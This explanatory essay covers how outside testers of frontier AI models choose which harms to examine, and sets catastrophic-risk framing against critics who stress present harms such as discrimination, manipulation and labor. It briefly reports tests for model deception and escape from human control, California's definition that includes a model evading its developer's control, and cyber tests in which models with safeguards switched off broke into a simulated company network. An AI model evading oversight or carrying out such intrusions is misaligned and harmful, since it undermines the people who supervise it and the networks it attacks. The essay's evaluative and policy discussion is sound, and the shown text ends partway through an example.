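# Catastrophic-risk framing and the external testing of AI models for societal and present-day harms

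## How outside testers of AI models come to examine some harms and not others

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Outside testers can check a developer's claims about its model and look for problems that the developer missed or had little reason to seek.

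Developers mostly ask outside testers to check whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, or behave in ways that escape human control. This emphasis fits catastrophic-risk framing, in which the purpose of testing is to prevent rare, very severe harm. AI ethics scholars and civil-society groups object that the emphasis leaves the harms of AI already in use without outside scrutiny. Others reply that expert testers are scarce and should focus on the most severe risks, leaving the rest to the laws and regulators that govern discrimination, data protection, consumer products, online platforms and employment.

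### The harms in dispute

The argument is about societal and present-day harms, meaning harms to people or institutions from AI in use now. Four kinds come up repeatedly.

Discrimination means treating people worse because of their sex, race, age, disability or a similar trait. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, lists cases in which automated systems wrongly denied welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages to people of color. Manipulation of users means steering what they believe, choose or feel by methods that bypass their judgment or work against their interests. Disputes about manipulation often include emotional dependence on a chatbot, whether or not anyone intended it.

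Labor harms affect workers and job applicants. They include lost jobs and pay, software that sets a punishing pace of work, and poor conditions for the people who label training data. Information harms occur when invented facts, fabricated images or disinformation make it harder for people to know what is true or what to trust.

These categories overlap with one another and with the severe risks. A biased hiring tool, for example, discriminates and also harms workers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes stricter outside review of AI companies, classes large-scale disinformation as deliberate misuse, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

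### Who tests, and on what terms

Some testers work for governments. The best-known government body, the UK AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year; its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less. Other testers work for small specialist non-profits and firms. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that all the specialist bodies together had perhaps a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier models. Academics and investigative journalists also test AI, usually without any arrangement with the developer.

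In an invited evaluation, the developer gives the tester access to the model, often before release, and the two agree on the scope. Uninvited testers work without the developer's agreement, usually after release and with the same access as any customer.

An invited tester may get things that no customer can: a model before its launch, a version with fewer safeguards, sometimes the model's written reasoning or internal documents. But according to Brundage and colleagues, even invited testers have mostly worked by sending questions and reading answers. They have rarely had a model more than a few weeks before launch, and have often had only days. Developers can influence the scope, timing and publication of the work, under contracts that regulators and the public seldom see. A tester who hopes to see the next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Several of the paper's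 authors work for testing organizations, and where they found no published source they relied on their own experience. They are well placed to describe this pressure, but they present it as something testers may face and don't show that any tester softened a finding.

Uninvited testers choose their own question and publish what they like, but their access is limited. They see only the product's outputs, and the company may limit their queries or change the model partway through without telling them. The law can also be a worry. A journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* described the US anti-hacking statute as a specter over the work, because collecting data automatically often breaks a company's terms of use. In the paper's survey, half of the auditors without a contract lacked data or technical access they needed, while no in-house auditor did. Only 11 respondents worked without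 a contract, so the exact share means little.

Auditors of hiring and lending software tend to reserve "third-party" for people who have no contract with the company, and call an outside contractor a second party. In frontier AI, "third-party" covers any outsider, including one who has signed a confidentiality agreement, so the term doesn't show whether a tester has a contract with the company.

### The older audits for discrimination

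Journalists and academics ran uninvited tests, often for discrimination, well before frontier models existed. In 2016 ProPublica reporters analyzed a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. By 2022 auditing had become a recognizable field. *Who Audits the Auditors?* identified 438 people and 189 organizations in or near the field and received 152 survey replies, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. These auditors had little power over the companies. Four in five had recommended changes that the company never made, and 89 percent of all respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems without public pressure. Most respondents were American, and the survey did not reach every kind of auditor.

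*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known audits of this type, tested software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold for classifying a photographed face as male or female. Existing collections of test faces contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so the two researchers assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. In April and May 2017, when the tests were run, the products were right about 88 to 94 percent of the time overall. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8 percent with Microsoft's product, 34.5 percent with Face++ and 34.7 percent with IBM's. For lighter-skinned men, it was at most 0.8 percent. Better photographs from the Nordic parliaments might have explained the gap, so the researchers looked separately at the South African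 pictures, which were of even quality, and found the same pattern. By August 2018, all three companies had released new versions with smaller gaps. The 2017 figures are therefore out of date, and they come from products that did one narrow task with a known right answer for every photograph.

### Testing a model and testing a product built on it

A frontier model has no single use, so a tester has to decide what to test. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a language model. The tool adds each résumé to a fixed set of instructions, has the model score it, and sends the highest-scoring tenth of applicants to a recruiter.

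A model-level test examines the language model apart from any particular use. For example, a tester might submit thousands of résumés, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare the scores. An application-level test examines a hiring tool as an employer uses it, and checks whether equally qualified women and men reach the recruiter at similar rates. The two tests can give different results. If the tool deletes names before the model reads the résumé, a bias found in the model-level test may never affect an applicant. A slight difference in average scores may also become a large difference in interviews if the tool keeps only the top tenth of applicants.

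Auditors have assessed hiring products at the application level, both with and without an invitation. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes two such audits. Contractors for pymetrics, which sells candidate screening, examined the company's code and ran the system on deliberately biased data. Auditors of its competitor HireVue relied on documents and interviews, and HireVue then made the final report available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

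Invited evaluations of frontier models are mostly model-level tests. Brundage and colleagues defend starting with these tests because one improvement to a model carries over into many products. They also want separate assessments of how AI behaves in particular high-risk settings, and do not treat either as a substitute for the other.

### From a named risk to a system card

Invited testers more often start from a document in which a company or a legislature has named a risk, while uninvited testers can start from a complaint or a hunch. Leading developers publish frameworks that set out which severe risks they track and how they respond. Legislators have started to do something similar. The EU's code of practice lists "systemic risks", and California has Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to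 Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, calls the California law the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

The California law is a good place to see what catastrophic-risk framing looks like on the page. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is damage to property, or loss of it, worth more than $1 billion. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

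- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Summaries sometimes get the threshold slightly wrong. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, for instance, mentions more than fifty deaths but leaves out serious injuries. An earlier draft of the law set the number at 100 people and required outside audits from 2030, according to California State Assembly staff. The enacted law doesn't require those audits, but it does require large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. These are developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained,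 or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Brookings counted roughly five to eight such companies.

The hiring tool's harm would fall outside the definition however many people it affected. If the tool turned away 100,000 qualified women, the harm would be spread over many separate decisions, with no deaths, injuries or destroyed property, and the model would have done none of the three listed things. A chatbot that worsened the mental health of thousands of users could cause serious injuries, but in thousands of separate incidents. Brundage and colleagues likewise found that the law does not cover what they call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Leaving these harms out of the statute does not make them lawful, but it means the statute gives developers no reason to hire anyone to look for them.

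Once a company has named a risk, it needs a threshold, a level of ability at which the model would be dangerous enough to require a response. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual sequence. Company staff test whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and test those. Outsiders may join at either stage to check the company's tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. A biologist might judge whether a set of laboratory questions covers the hard steps in making a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

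The Forum considers outside assessment especially valuable for models that are near or past a threshold. A harm for which the company has set no threshold cannot prompt an assessment in this way. Even testers who are free to choose their methods may be examining a claim about severe risk that someone else chose. The Forum's report covers practices that its members use or have considered, and it acknowledges that the members differ, so a company can still invite outsiders to study something else.

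Testers then need access and a contract. The Forum recommends that they receive only the minimum information they need, sign confidentiality agreements and, when they are supplementing the company's own team, have a well-defined scope of work. These terms are sensible for security, but they also limit what testers can see to what is relevant to the risk they were hired to examine. A version of the model without safeguards is useful for finding out what information about pathogens it can provide, but someone studying emotional dependence would probably want records of how real users talk to it over weeks or months. Brundage and colleagues note that audits typically cover harms that appear in a single use of a system.

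Finally, the developer puts the result in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which they can do in a system card. A developer may add outside tests for bias or manipulation, but SB 53 does not require any.

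Published evaluation reports can leave out much of how the testing was done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems, written by developers and outsiders from 2023 to 2025. Each topic received 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers had evaluated, 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on how the testers were chosen and paid. Readers could usually find out which risk the testers had examined, but rarely what they had been allowed to see. The scores measure only how much the reports disclosed, and the reports predate SB 53.

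## The critics' case: a focus on catastrophe leaves present harms unexamined

The dispute over what to test AI models for became public in the autumn of 2023, when the British government invited other governments and the leading AI companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had put £100 million into a taskforce to evaluate models inside government, noting that only the companies building them were testing them. In a speech covered in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, Sunak said that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that the summit should focus on dangers of that scale.

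### What the critics signed and what they asked of testers

On October 30, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) coordinated it with two other British groups, the digital-rights campaigns Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included the main American, European and international union federations, Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla, and a former chair of the government's own AI Council. In the letter, which the TUC published in full, they called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". Their examples of present harm were dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. The letter contained nothing about testing. The signatories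 asked that the communities most exposed to AI get an "equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

A smaller group that did get into the summit made more specific demands in the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), signed by seven organizations and five individuals. The signatories included the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group; the Ada Lovelace Institute; the AI Now Institute; the Algorithmic Justice League; and Deborah Raji, a co-author of *Who Audits the Auditors?*. They wanted laws requiring independent testing at every stage of development and use. They said any new testing institute should examine AI in the places where people use it and ask whether AI is the right tool for the task. It should also be free of industry influence, with access on terms set by regulators and researchers. They warned governments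 not to delay basic rules on transparency and testing while more research was done.

On the summit's second day, Sunak announced that companies had agreed to testing before release. Amba Kak, then head of AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, welcomed the momentum but called a voluntary agreement fragile until lawmakers wrote it into regulation (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). Kak asked whether evaluators had the incentives, money, access and legal protection to be independent. Kak wanted enforceable consequences for the harms they found, and no wide release of a system until its developer had dealt with them. Kak also asked what would happen to systems already on the market with known effects on jobs, privacy and information.

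The fourth document was an American letter, *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024). In March 2024, 21 organizations sent it to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and, within it, the new US AI Safety Institute. The signatories, some of them members of the institute's own consortium, included Data & Society, CDT, the ACLU, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Consumer Reports and the Union of Concerned Scientists. They asked that the institute cover "more prosaic automated decision systems" as well as highly advanced ones, and that NIST hire and spend accordingly. They also wanted NIST to take a sociotechnical approach, which means studying a system together with the people and institutions around it.

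None of the four asked governments to stop testing for catastrophic risks. The letter to Raimondo accepted that novel risks deserve "some attention".

### Five arguments that often travel together

The critics make at least five arguments, and a reader can accept some and reject others. The table separates the premises that evidence could settle from those that are value judgments.

| Argument | Empirical premises | Value premise | Conclusion |
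|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and money are finite | Testers, funds and political attention are limited. Work on catastrophe takes some of them away from present harms. | Present harms deserve a substantial share. | Governments should move some testing effort to present harms. |
| Whoever defines "safety" decides which expertise counts | The usual definition favors technical and security specialists. They miss harms that other experts would see. | Those other harms matter too. | Testing bodies should widen the definition and hire more kinds of experts. |
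| Developers protect their business model | Developers influence what invited testers examine. They prefer tests that leave their way of making money alone. | The public interest should come first. | People independent of developers should set the scope. |
| Documented harms come first | Good evidence shows AI harming people now. The evidence for catastrophe is much weaker. | Better-documented harms deserve priority. | Testers should start with present harms. |
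| Affected people have no seat | People subject to AI notice harms that others miss. They have little part in setting the scope. | People who bear a risk should have a say in what testers examine. | Testing bodies should give them that say. |

Critics often support the argument about money by comparing budgets. *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh's article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares the €113 million that technology companies had spent on lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million that a leading European fund spent on AI advocacy for human rights and democracy. But the larger figure covers technology companies' lobbying in general, so the comparison shows that industry can outspend civil society, not that money is moving from present harms to catastrophic ones. The letter to Raimondo makes a stronger argument, because NIST faced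 budget cuts and hiring a specialist for one subject could easily mean hiring one fewer for another.

The best figures on displacement come from academic publishing. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers stayed at about 5 to 7 percent of the total, while their yearly count grew from 318 to 1,213. So ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew, although it might otherwise have grown faster. Conference papers are also at best a rough guide to where testers spend their time. Researchers have separately used experiments to study whether talk of catastrophe lowers public concern about present harms.

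The argument over how to define safety has a long history outside AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recalls that American carmakers once explained safety as a matter of engineering, education and enforcement. That kept attention off car design until Ralph Nader's 1965 book redefined safety as protecting the people in and around cars. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the usual narrow definition of AI safety the "Catastrophic Conception" and argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and others.

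Silva and Oduro tried to measure how the narrow definition affects research. They found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. About 1 percent of safety papers studied people and 0.4 percent audited a system, compared with 11 and 5 percent of ethics papers. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align models, harmed speakers of African American English. These papers presented the finding as ethics, although a safety measure caused the harm.

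Part of this contrast follows from Silva and Oduro's definition of safety, which they took from developers' frameworks and which classes most work on bias as ethics. They acknowledge this and separately checked the wording of the abstracts. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described racial harm in the language of safety. A bigger difficulty in applying the findings to external evaluation is that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with dangerous capabilities, biological risk, deception or control. Those subjects dominate the invited evaluation of frontier models, which evidently differs from academic safety research.

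*Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) gives a first-hand account of the November 2023 workshop at which NIST began planning the US institute. The proposed working groups included one on society and technology. Serena Oduro, of Data & Society, asked that every group address bias and discrimination, since they are relevant to both evaluation and synthetic content. NIST did not act on the request, and the society and technology group became one on safety and security. This is one participant's recollection, but it shows how the choice of categories affected which concerns were included in the work.

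Kak asked why a developer would change a product in ways that cut into its profits. The AI Now Institute had made a related point in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), warning that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to undergo audits for broadly defined risks, lets a company or its auditor choose the issues "least threatening to their interests". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, accuses AI executives of marketing their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation, to avoid liability under existing laws.

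Marsh offers a milder explanation, that well-meaning technologists find the newest technology more interesting than duller, more immediate harms. That would produce the same pattern of tests without any plan to protect profits. The idea of such a plan also fits poorly with the record on bias. The AI Now report lists Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM, Amazon and others as having launched tools or programs for auditing their own systems, often with the stated aim of reducing bias. Companies evidently accept some tests for discrimination. They may resist more when a test examines data collection, market power or the time users spend with a product, but the incentive alone doesn't show that a developer refused such a test.

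Critics most often argue from documented harm. The communique refers to "a decade's worth of evidence", and the letter to Raimondo cites research and reporting on algorithms that cut off care for elderly patients, racial bias in medical answers from language models, and a pregnant woman's arrest after a false facial-recognition match. This evidence strongly supports the claim that AI harms people now. But much of it concerns facial recognition and decision software rather than frontier models, so it doesn't by itself show that the testers of frontier models are the right people to investigate.

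The same letter, from March 2024, called the evidence for existential risk "in many ways speculative". That judgment has since become contentious among critics of the industry. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that the damage is already visible, without any future catastrophe. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which Jacobin published a week earlier, objects to the habit on the left of dismissing warnings as "criti-hype", criticism that flatters the industry by exaggerating its product's power.

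A reader who accepts both empirical premises can still reject the conclusion by giving more weight to severity than to certainty. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton did so in a 2023 interview that Silva and Oduro quote, calling machines that replace humans as the leading intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Kak responded by questioning how severity is measured. Borrowing a point from US Vice President Kamala Harris, Kak said that losing health coverage is existential for an elderly person. Silva and Oduro go further and argue that racism against Black people is already a catastrophe, and that a field cannot recognize this if it reserves the word for everyone's extinction.

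The letter to Raimondo gives a second reason for starting with present harms, one that doesn't depend on how harms are ranked. It calls the methods for finding and fixing today's harms "evergreen" and argues that practice with them would prepare NIST for new dangers. Some methods carry over, such as testing before release and monitoring afterward, but an audit of who gets job interviews, for example, teaches a tester little about a model's knowledge of pathogens.

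There is good evidence that affected people lack representation at the summits. Kak was "one of woefully few civil society voices" in the room, and the communique's signatories said that they could not speak for the communities affected. The evidence is weaker for the contracts that set the scope of a particular test, because so little about them is public. The premise that affected people notice what others miss also needs evidence in each case. A warehouse worker knows what pace the software sets, but an applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that a tool was involved.

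### The radical objection to a longer test list

Two weeks after Bletchley, Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, warned critics in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) against accepting a broad meaning of safety. Harris had just offered one that covered threats to individuals as well as to humanity, and it worried Chen more than a narrow meaning did. Chen argued that once discrimination and the treatment of workers count as safety problems, governments will respond with standards and reporting requirements, and the discussion will no longer cover the constant surveillance and the decline of workers' power that make AI profitable.

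Chen takes the precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and it defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this definition made violence by the police and prisons seem legitimate so long as officials followed procedure. Reformers who had wanted less violence were left arguing for better-run police departments, and the policies helped fill America's prisons. Chen feared that AI activists would likewise be left with "a routine of technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation".

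Others had raised the same worry about audits for bias. *Moving Beyond Audits* quotes Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who argued that research on algorithmic fairness discourages the more basic question of whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly. Suppose a test shows that a hiring tool sends equal shares of qualified men and women to the recruiter. The result doesn't show whether software should rank applicants at all, or what the people who labeled the tool's training data earned. Marsh mentions Kenyan workers who received between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling toxic text for ChatGPT. A good test result might even make such questions harder to raise, because the company can point to it. *Unsafe at any AUC* adds that reducing a model's bias can make it better at surveillance. For example, a face-recognition system that identifies dark-skinned people more accurately is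 fairer by the usual measure but also better at tracking them.

This argument depends on three empirical claims: governments that classify a harm as a safety problem respond with technical procedures, those procedures take the product and the business behind it for granted, and campaigners who take part have less energy or standing left for fights over data, wages and ownership. It also depends on a value judgment that those fights matter more than improving the product. If all this is right, adding labor harms to a list of tests could leave workers in a worse position than before.

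The third premise has the least support. Chen relies on an analogy with policing and names no campaign about AI that testing has weakened. AI Now itself credits uninvited audits such as *Gender Shades* with galvanizing advocacy, which is evidence against the premise. The warning seems to fit better where testing has become a routine that the company pays for and helps to define.

### Where the two positions conflict

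The communique demands laws on independent testing, and the letter to Raimondo asks NIST to consolidate its methods and encourage their use. By Chen's argument, both could help build the bureaucracy he warned about. Yet the same people have made both cases. The letter to Raimondo, which came four months after Chen's essay, names him as a contact, and AI Now signed that letter, the communique and the Bletchley letter.

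This is more consistent than it looks. Chen agreed that AI should be safe and praised the people working on it, but objected to using "safety" as the label for every complaint. The communique calls for evaluators to question whether AI is the appropriate tool at all, which is close to what Gansky and McDonald want people to ask. Testing can also supply evidence for a ban, if a legislature is willing to pass one.

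The main conflict is over priorities. AI Now argues in its report that audits put the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. It contrasts open-ended audits with inspections in which a regulator checks a company against a clear legal standard, as Australia's competition authority did with the algorithms of the travel site Trivago. If inspections are the better model, civil-society groups should use their limited staff to win firm rules. The groups that wrote to Raimondo also wanted to improve measurement, and attending every meeting about test scope would take much of their time.

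Both views surfaced when leaders of the US institute met academics and civil-society groups in September 2024. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), participants asked the institute to cover a spectrum of risks, test models in the settings where people use them, and bring in anthropologists and linguists. One said that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, so it is not a property of the model. But some thought governments should examine how AI, and talk about AI safety, shift power between groups, rather than keep asking civil society to list harms. An institute could meet the first set of requests by changing its test plan, but studying shifts in power would need a different kind of inquiry.

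### From Bletchley to the 2026 India summit

The summits soon moved away from catastrophe and, at least on paper, adopted much of the agenda the critics had asked for. According to a report by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), the 2025 Paris meeting covered human rights, the environment and the future of work, and 58 countries signed its closing statement. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had "impact" as its theme.

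A month before the Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute and two partner organizations wrote that the formal commitments from the AI summits still covered "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and had much less on labor, competition or children's safety. They asked whether civil society should attend at all. After the summit, Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) called the involvement of civil society and affected communities "woefully absent from the start". *India AI Summit*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, listed lost jobs and algorithmic bias among the subjects missing from the agenda.

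In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) give a warning similar to Chen's, this time about Delhi. They found that governments and companies had adopted words such as "accountability" and "democratization" while making vague commitments, mostly about getting more people to use AI. They propose tying these words to particulars, for example by comparing promises about the future of work with data workers' accounts. They want more empirical evidence, including on bias and on harm from AI in welfare and policing, so they don't share the radical suspicion of measurement itself.

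The sequence of summits counts against the view that catastrophic-risk framing is the main obstacle. When the summits put less emphasis on catastrophe, much of the attention went to investment and national ambition, and present harms gained little. A 2026 commentary in the Deccan Herald concluded that Bletchley, though exclusive, had come closest to concrete commitments and had at least brought AI's advocates face to face with their critics.

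Government testing bodies moved further from what the critics wanted. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to serve as industry's main point of contact and focus on national security and competitiveness. Britain had already renamed its institute and ruled out work on bias. Oduro thought both changes favored addressing harms that threaten the state over harms to members of the public.

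The demand for independence is the part of the critics' case that has changed least. In September 2026, amid fresh warnings about AI safety, Kak called for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", in a comment that the AI Now Institute reproduces. This demand doesn't require ranking present harms against future ones, because a developer whose consent is needed can keep testers from examining either.

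## The case for dividing the work: severe risks to model testers, other harms to other regimes

A common answer to the critics is that scarce expert testers should concentrate on severe risks and leave other harms to regulators, courts and independent auditors. Britain's decision to rule out work on bias at its AI institute reflects this view. People who hold it can accept that discrimination and other present harms are serious.

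The case for dividing the work combines two arguments. The first is that expert testers should put severe risks first. The second is that employers, sector regulators and courts can detect discrimination better than model testers can. Neither argument is enough alone. If severe risks come first but nobody else examines discrimination, the critics' complaint is unanswered. And even if regulators are better at finding discrimination, it doesn't follow that model testers should spend their time on weapons.

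### Why severe risks might come first

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of the priority argument about six months before the Bletchley summit. It proposed testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing weapons, and for any tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper used "extreme" to mean damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable political disruption such as a war between states. California later set much lower thresholds for catastrophic risk.

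In 2023, researchers already tested models for gender and racial bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but very few tests covered harm on an extreme scale. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed adding tests for extreme risks while keeping the existing ones. They left out what they called structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. Many labor harms would fall into that group, but manipulation would not, since the paper lists persuasion and manipulation among the dangerous capabilities.

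Supporters of dividing the work point to several differences between severe risks and harms such as discrimination. One is that severe harm may be impossible to undo. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), written by independent experts, treats irreversibility as one mark of a systemic risk. It also lists harm that spreads faster than defenses can respond and harm that a small group can cause on a large scale. An engineered pathogen could have all three features. A biased hiring tool is easier to put right, because the employer can correct it and, in principle, reconsider the applicants. But some harm from discrimination is also irreversible. A patient wrongly refused a kidney transplant, for example, may die before anyone corrects the algorithm. Supporters therefore need to cite scale as well as irreversibility.

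Severe risks also grow as models improve. A model that cannot navigate a company's network is no threat to it, whatever the user intends, but its successor may be. Discrimination doesn't need an advanced model; the scores that ProPublica examined in 2016 came from much simpler software. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this contrast, citing research in which larger models became more prejudiced against African American English even as they understood it better. Supporters of dividing the work can still reply that older and weaker models also discriminate, so people other than the newest model's testers can study the problem.

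Timing is another reason to divide the work. Release exposes a model to everyone who might misuse it, and if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make the model work), nobody can recall the copies. A tester who discovers a dangerous ability a month after release may be too late. By then a bias will also have done harm, but the developer can change the model to prevent more. Something like this happened after *Gender Shades*, when the companies released improved versions of products already on sale.

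Finally, some severe risks call for unusual knowledge and access. Some of the weapons knowledge a tester needs is secret, which favors government institutes with links to defense laboratories. The tester may also need a version of the model without its safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what testers need into access to the model, information about it, and time. Publishing the test can also be hazardous. Shevlane and colleagues warn that someone could use its questions about dangerous skills to train a model in those skills.

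A bias tester can often use a product as an ordinary customer and publish the questions so that others can repeat the test. That makes bias well suited to uninvited evaluation, although *Who Audits the Auditors?* found that public access is not always enough. Special access need not stay scarce, however. *Expanding External Access* argues that technical measures and safeguards from other industries could probably address the main risks of giving outsiders more access.

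The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety part of the EU code took a similar view of what the law should cover. In a closing statement of July 2025, which appears with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties for the most advanced models apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their immediate worry was the number of companies affected. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

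The chairs were interpreting a legal definition and did not claim that discrimination matters less. But their interpretation makes it hard to include discrimination in that definition, because models well behind the frontier can discriminate too.

The same statement supports the claim that expert testers are scarce. The chairs wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and called the market for top technical staff willing to work in government "extremely tight". They noted that Britain's institute had recruited through a head-hunting team that traveled to California. This shortage is less of an obstacle to testing for bias. OpenAI rarely tries to hire experts on employment discrimination, so an institute with enough money could add them without losing its specialists in cyberattacks.

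### How far the dangerous capabilities have come

In 2023 the priority argument was largely a forecast. By December 2026 test results supported it, most clearly for cyberattacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level ones. In 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of them. The same model was the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

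AISI then spent five months on a much harder test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the test, a simulated company network, or "range", called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

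The conditions favored the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models can do without restraint, which is different from what a member of the public could do with them.

The episode fits the priority argument well. The ability appeared within a few model releases, and testing it took access and expertise that a journalist with a ChatGPT subscription would not have had. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release and on terms that ordinary customers don't get. A specialist security firm helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's authority on cyber defense, reviewed the design. After the results came out, the Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

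The evidence for biology is more mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help. Models were also much more useful than PhD-level experts for working out why an experiment had failed. Designing plasmids, the small loops of DNA used in genetic engineering, might now take days instead of weeks.

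Active Site's randomized trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives some reason for caution. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. The AI group had no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, which was completing all the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. It did better on 16 of 17 steps, so the models may have helped by an amount too small for the trial to detect reliably. The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, given how much changed in cyber testing over a similar period.

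### Ten weeks of testing

These results bear on how likely a disaster is, and an invented example shows how much that likelihood matters. Suppose an AI institute has ten tester-weeks to examine a new model. It worries that the model could help someone carry out a biological attack, and that it will discriminate when employers use it to rank applicants.

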